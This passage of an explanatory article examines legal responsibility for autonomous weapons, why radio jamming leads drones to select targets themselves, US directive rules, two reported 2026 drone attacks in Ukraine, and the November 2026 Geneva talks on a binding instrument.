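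National military law can fill part of this gap. American service members, for example, can face a court martial for dereliction of duty even if they intended no harm. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Pentagon position that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. This position assigns responsibility without ensuring that those people have the means to act. If commanders are to answer for a fleet, the services should give them its error reports before each mission and the power to ground it.

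### What the state owes

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation. A government would have a weak case if it argued that a drone is not a member of its forces, because people built, approved and launched the drone, and their acts count.

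This avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent and of deciding whether the developer, the reviewer or the officer deserves the most blame. But the state owes compensation only if it broke the law. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the drone killed a family anyway, the attack may have been lawful, and surviving relatives may have no right to compensation. Enforcement is also weak, since families can seldom sue a foreign state for what it does in war, and international courts usually need the state's consent. A government that uses autonomous weapons could promise payments without proof of fault, much as British insurers pay first after a driverless car crashes.

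### How jamming moves decisions into the weapon

A drone pilot sees through a radio link, and an enemy can drown the signal in noise. In open air, with similar antennas, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal is roughly

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ their distances from the drone. Suppose both have the same power, and the jammer stands beside the target. When the drone is 500 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jamming is 400 times as strong as the signal. The link therefore tends to fail on the final approach, just when a person would most want to call off the attack.

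A drone that turns back whenever this happens is easy to defeat, so engineers let it finish the approach alone. The pilot marks a truck on the video, and the drone's software follows it for the last kilometre. If the truck disappears behind a barn and two trucks come out, the software has to pick out the one the pilot marked. One more seemingly small change lets the drone look for any truck by itself, and the software then selects the target.

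The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves after losing their link. A drone could finish attacking a truck that its pilot had marked, but it could not start searching for another target. This rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so an approved autonomous weapon could keep choosing targets within its limits. Under the 2023 edition's rule to end the attack or ask an operator, an autonomous weapon that has lost its link can only end the attack, because no operator can answer. It therefore needs an onboard timer and boundary that end the attack without a message from anyone.

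War on the Rocks notes that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important to it. But autonomy is not always the only way to operate drones under jamming. Russian and Ukrainian forces also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which carries the pilot's commands and is unaffected by radio jamming. The cable is only a partial solution because it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

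### Two attacks in Ukraine in 2026

Two reported attacks suggest that some drones already choose targets without a communications link. The evidence for both attacks comes from people with a stake in the story.

Areej writes that a 10 June report claimed Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to identify and attack targets without a person in the loop. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, they had been cut off from their communications link and relied on onboard AI. Areej cites no independent confirmation, and a developer benefits from a reputation for weapons that work under jamming. It also matters what the soldiers who launched the drones had decided, because sending them to attack anyone in a marked trench where only enemy soldiers were fighting is very different from letting them search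 a village.

The other attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* relays a New York Times report that the Russian drone, a Molniya, carried an Nvidia computer module and no radio antenna. Ukrainian investigators said it had chosen its own final target. But the article later reports that a human operator picked the target before machine vision locked on. Areej reports that the drone had "apparently no antenna" and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it was fully autonomous.

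If the drone really had no antenna, nobody could have steered it or called it back by radio after launch. Someone might still have chosen the petrol station before launch, by entering its coordinates or loading a picture of it, which would make the drone much like an older guided missile. Or the software might have searched for a type of target, such as parked vehicles. Only the search would make the drone autonomous under the American definition. Independent experts would need the drone's software to determine how the target was chosen.

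The missing antenna does not excuse the people who used the drone, whether a person or the software selected the target. If a person deliberately selected a civilian petrol station, that person attacked it, however the drone was guided. If the software selected it, the people who launched the drone had sent it into a city without being able to direct it at a specific military target, which may itself break the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

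Areej stresses that neither drone was reported to have learned from the battlefield. A weapon that did learn this way would be even harder to test or predict, and an enemy could use camouflage and deception to teach it the wrong lessons.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a text. After a review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, Anews reports. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

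The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. It falls well short of the finished binding instrument that the UN secretary-general had sought by the end of 2026.

The level of support for binding rules depends on how it is measured. In the previous month, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority and are not binding. Voting for such a resolution commits a government to less than taking a position in treaty talks does. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating binding rules, according to TechRadar. Halfway through it, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher count.

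States that want a treaty have argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and that existing law does not specify how much control a commander must keep. They also distrust voluntary policies because governments can change them at will. NSPM-11 supports that concern, since a single presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within three months.

Human Rights Watch named the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the experts' report in September. In earlier rounds, American diplomats had said that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, and that they preferred a non-binding code. Russia had also called existing law sufficient and new restrictions premature. The American argument about accuracy has some merit, because a drone with no crew to protect can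 wait longer before firing. But accurate aim does not help a civilian whom the software has mistaken for a soldier. Outsiders would need error rates to test the claim, and governments rarely publish them.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate negotiations for a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, since a commander cannot direct such a weapon lawfully. It also wants them to ban those that target people directly. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within a second, and the Red Cross has long objected on ethical grounds to leaving a decision to kill to sensors and software. It would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets and the area and time in which they operate.

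These positions would lead to different orders in the field. If the ten Ukrainian drones did hunt soldiers by themselves, the Red Cross's proposal would ban them, while the American directive would allow them after review. Both could allow a drone that spends five minutes searching an empty stretch of desert for tanks.

Any treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person to select the target, and an update could change this in minutes. An attack may also destroy the drone and its records. States could agree to keep sealed records on the ground of who ordered each launch, which targets were permitted, and where and when the weapon had to stop. But they would have to trust one another to produce these records after an attack that killed civilians, when a government has the most reason to withhold them.
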